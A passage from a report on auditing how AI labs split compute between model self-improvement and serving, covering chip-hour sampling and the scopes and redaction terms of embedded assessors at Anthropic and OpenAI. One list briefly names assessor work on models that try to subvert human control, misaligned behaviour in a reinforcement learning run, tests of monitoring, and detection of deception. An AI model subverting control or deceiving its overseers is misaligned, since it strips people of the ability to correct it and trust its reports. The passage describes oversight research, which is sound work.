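The auditor can avoid this problem by sampling chip-hours instead of jobs. A program picks 200 of the 30 million serving hours at random, and the auditor traces the job that was running in each. A job that used a thousand times as many hours as another is then a thousand times as likely to be picked. Financial auditors use the same method, called monetary unit sampling, to give large transactions more weight. If 14 of the 200 sampled hours had fed training, the auditor would estimate that 7% of serving compute fed training. The Wilson range would be 1.3 to 3.4 million hours, which would give a corrected self-improvement share of 58.3% to 60.4%.

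Sampling by hours also works for shared inference servers, which a scheduler records as single jobs lasting weeks. The auditor can pick a random moment on a server and trace one of the requests it was handling, with requests that used more of the server more likely to be chosen.

An audit of the hours labelled as serving can find only research that the company recorded as serving, so the auditor also needs a sample from the 57 million hours labelled as improving the company's models. If 3% of those were actually serving, moving those 1.7 million hours back to serving would offset most of the 2.1 million moved the other way.

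Tracing shows purpose better than any of the other checks, but it relies on the organization's records. The auditor can't sample a job that is missing from the list, so they should first confirm the total with suppliers. Logs may also not record why someone ran a job, in which case the auditor has to ask the people responsible.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Assessors who work inside a company can ask those questions and follow up on the answers. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. During that period, Anthropic also announced that six METR employees would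 work in its offices with company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). However, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models for the assessment, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR examined part of Anthropic's compute allocation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that lists "training compute in each domain" among the data Anthropic provided, along with measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The list doesn't include serving compute or job records. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up research, and it used the compute data to rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Answering that question doesn't require auditing the labels or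 the split between research and serving.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information before publication, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic might also redact a detailed compute split, since it would show competitors where the company was investing.

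METR accepted no payment from Anthropic but did accept free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data. This may be reasonable for a study of research speed, but an audit of labels that Claude wrote would be more independent if it used ordinary software or another company's model.

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organizations. The scopes quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and the assessors' own announcements concern how models behave and whether safeguards work:

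- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to study whether models try to subvert human control.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test the company's monitoring.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models and help monitor training runs.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.

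None of these scopes includes compute allocation. METR's access to rollouts could help confirm that the rollouts came from the training run named in their labels, but it would not show how many chip-hours they used or whether other jobs were labeled correctly.

The terms on publication also differ. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) says that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and that Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. An audit under Transluce's terms might therefore have to leave out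 the compute used by internal research agents.

Critics also object to the limits on whom assessors can talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Restrictions on interviews would seriously hinder a compute audit, because anyone in the company could be the person who knows why a sampled job ran.

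Under its terms, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, an arrangement that would suit a compute audit well. An auditor could give a board committee the full ledger and list of errors, and publish only the corrected self-improvement share, its range and any remaining discrepancies. The company could then keep its experiments and supplier prices confidential, provided it had no right to redact the published error rate.
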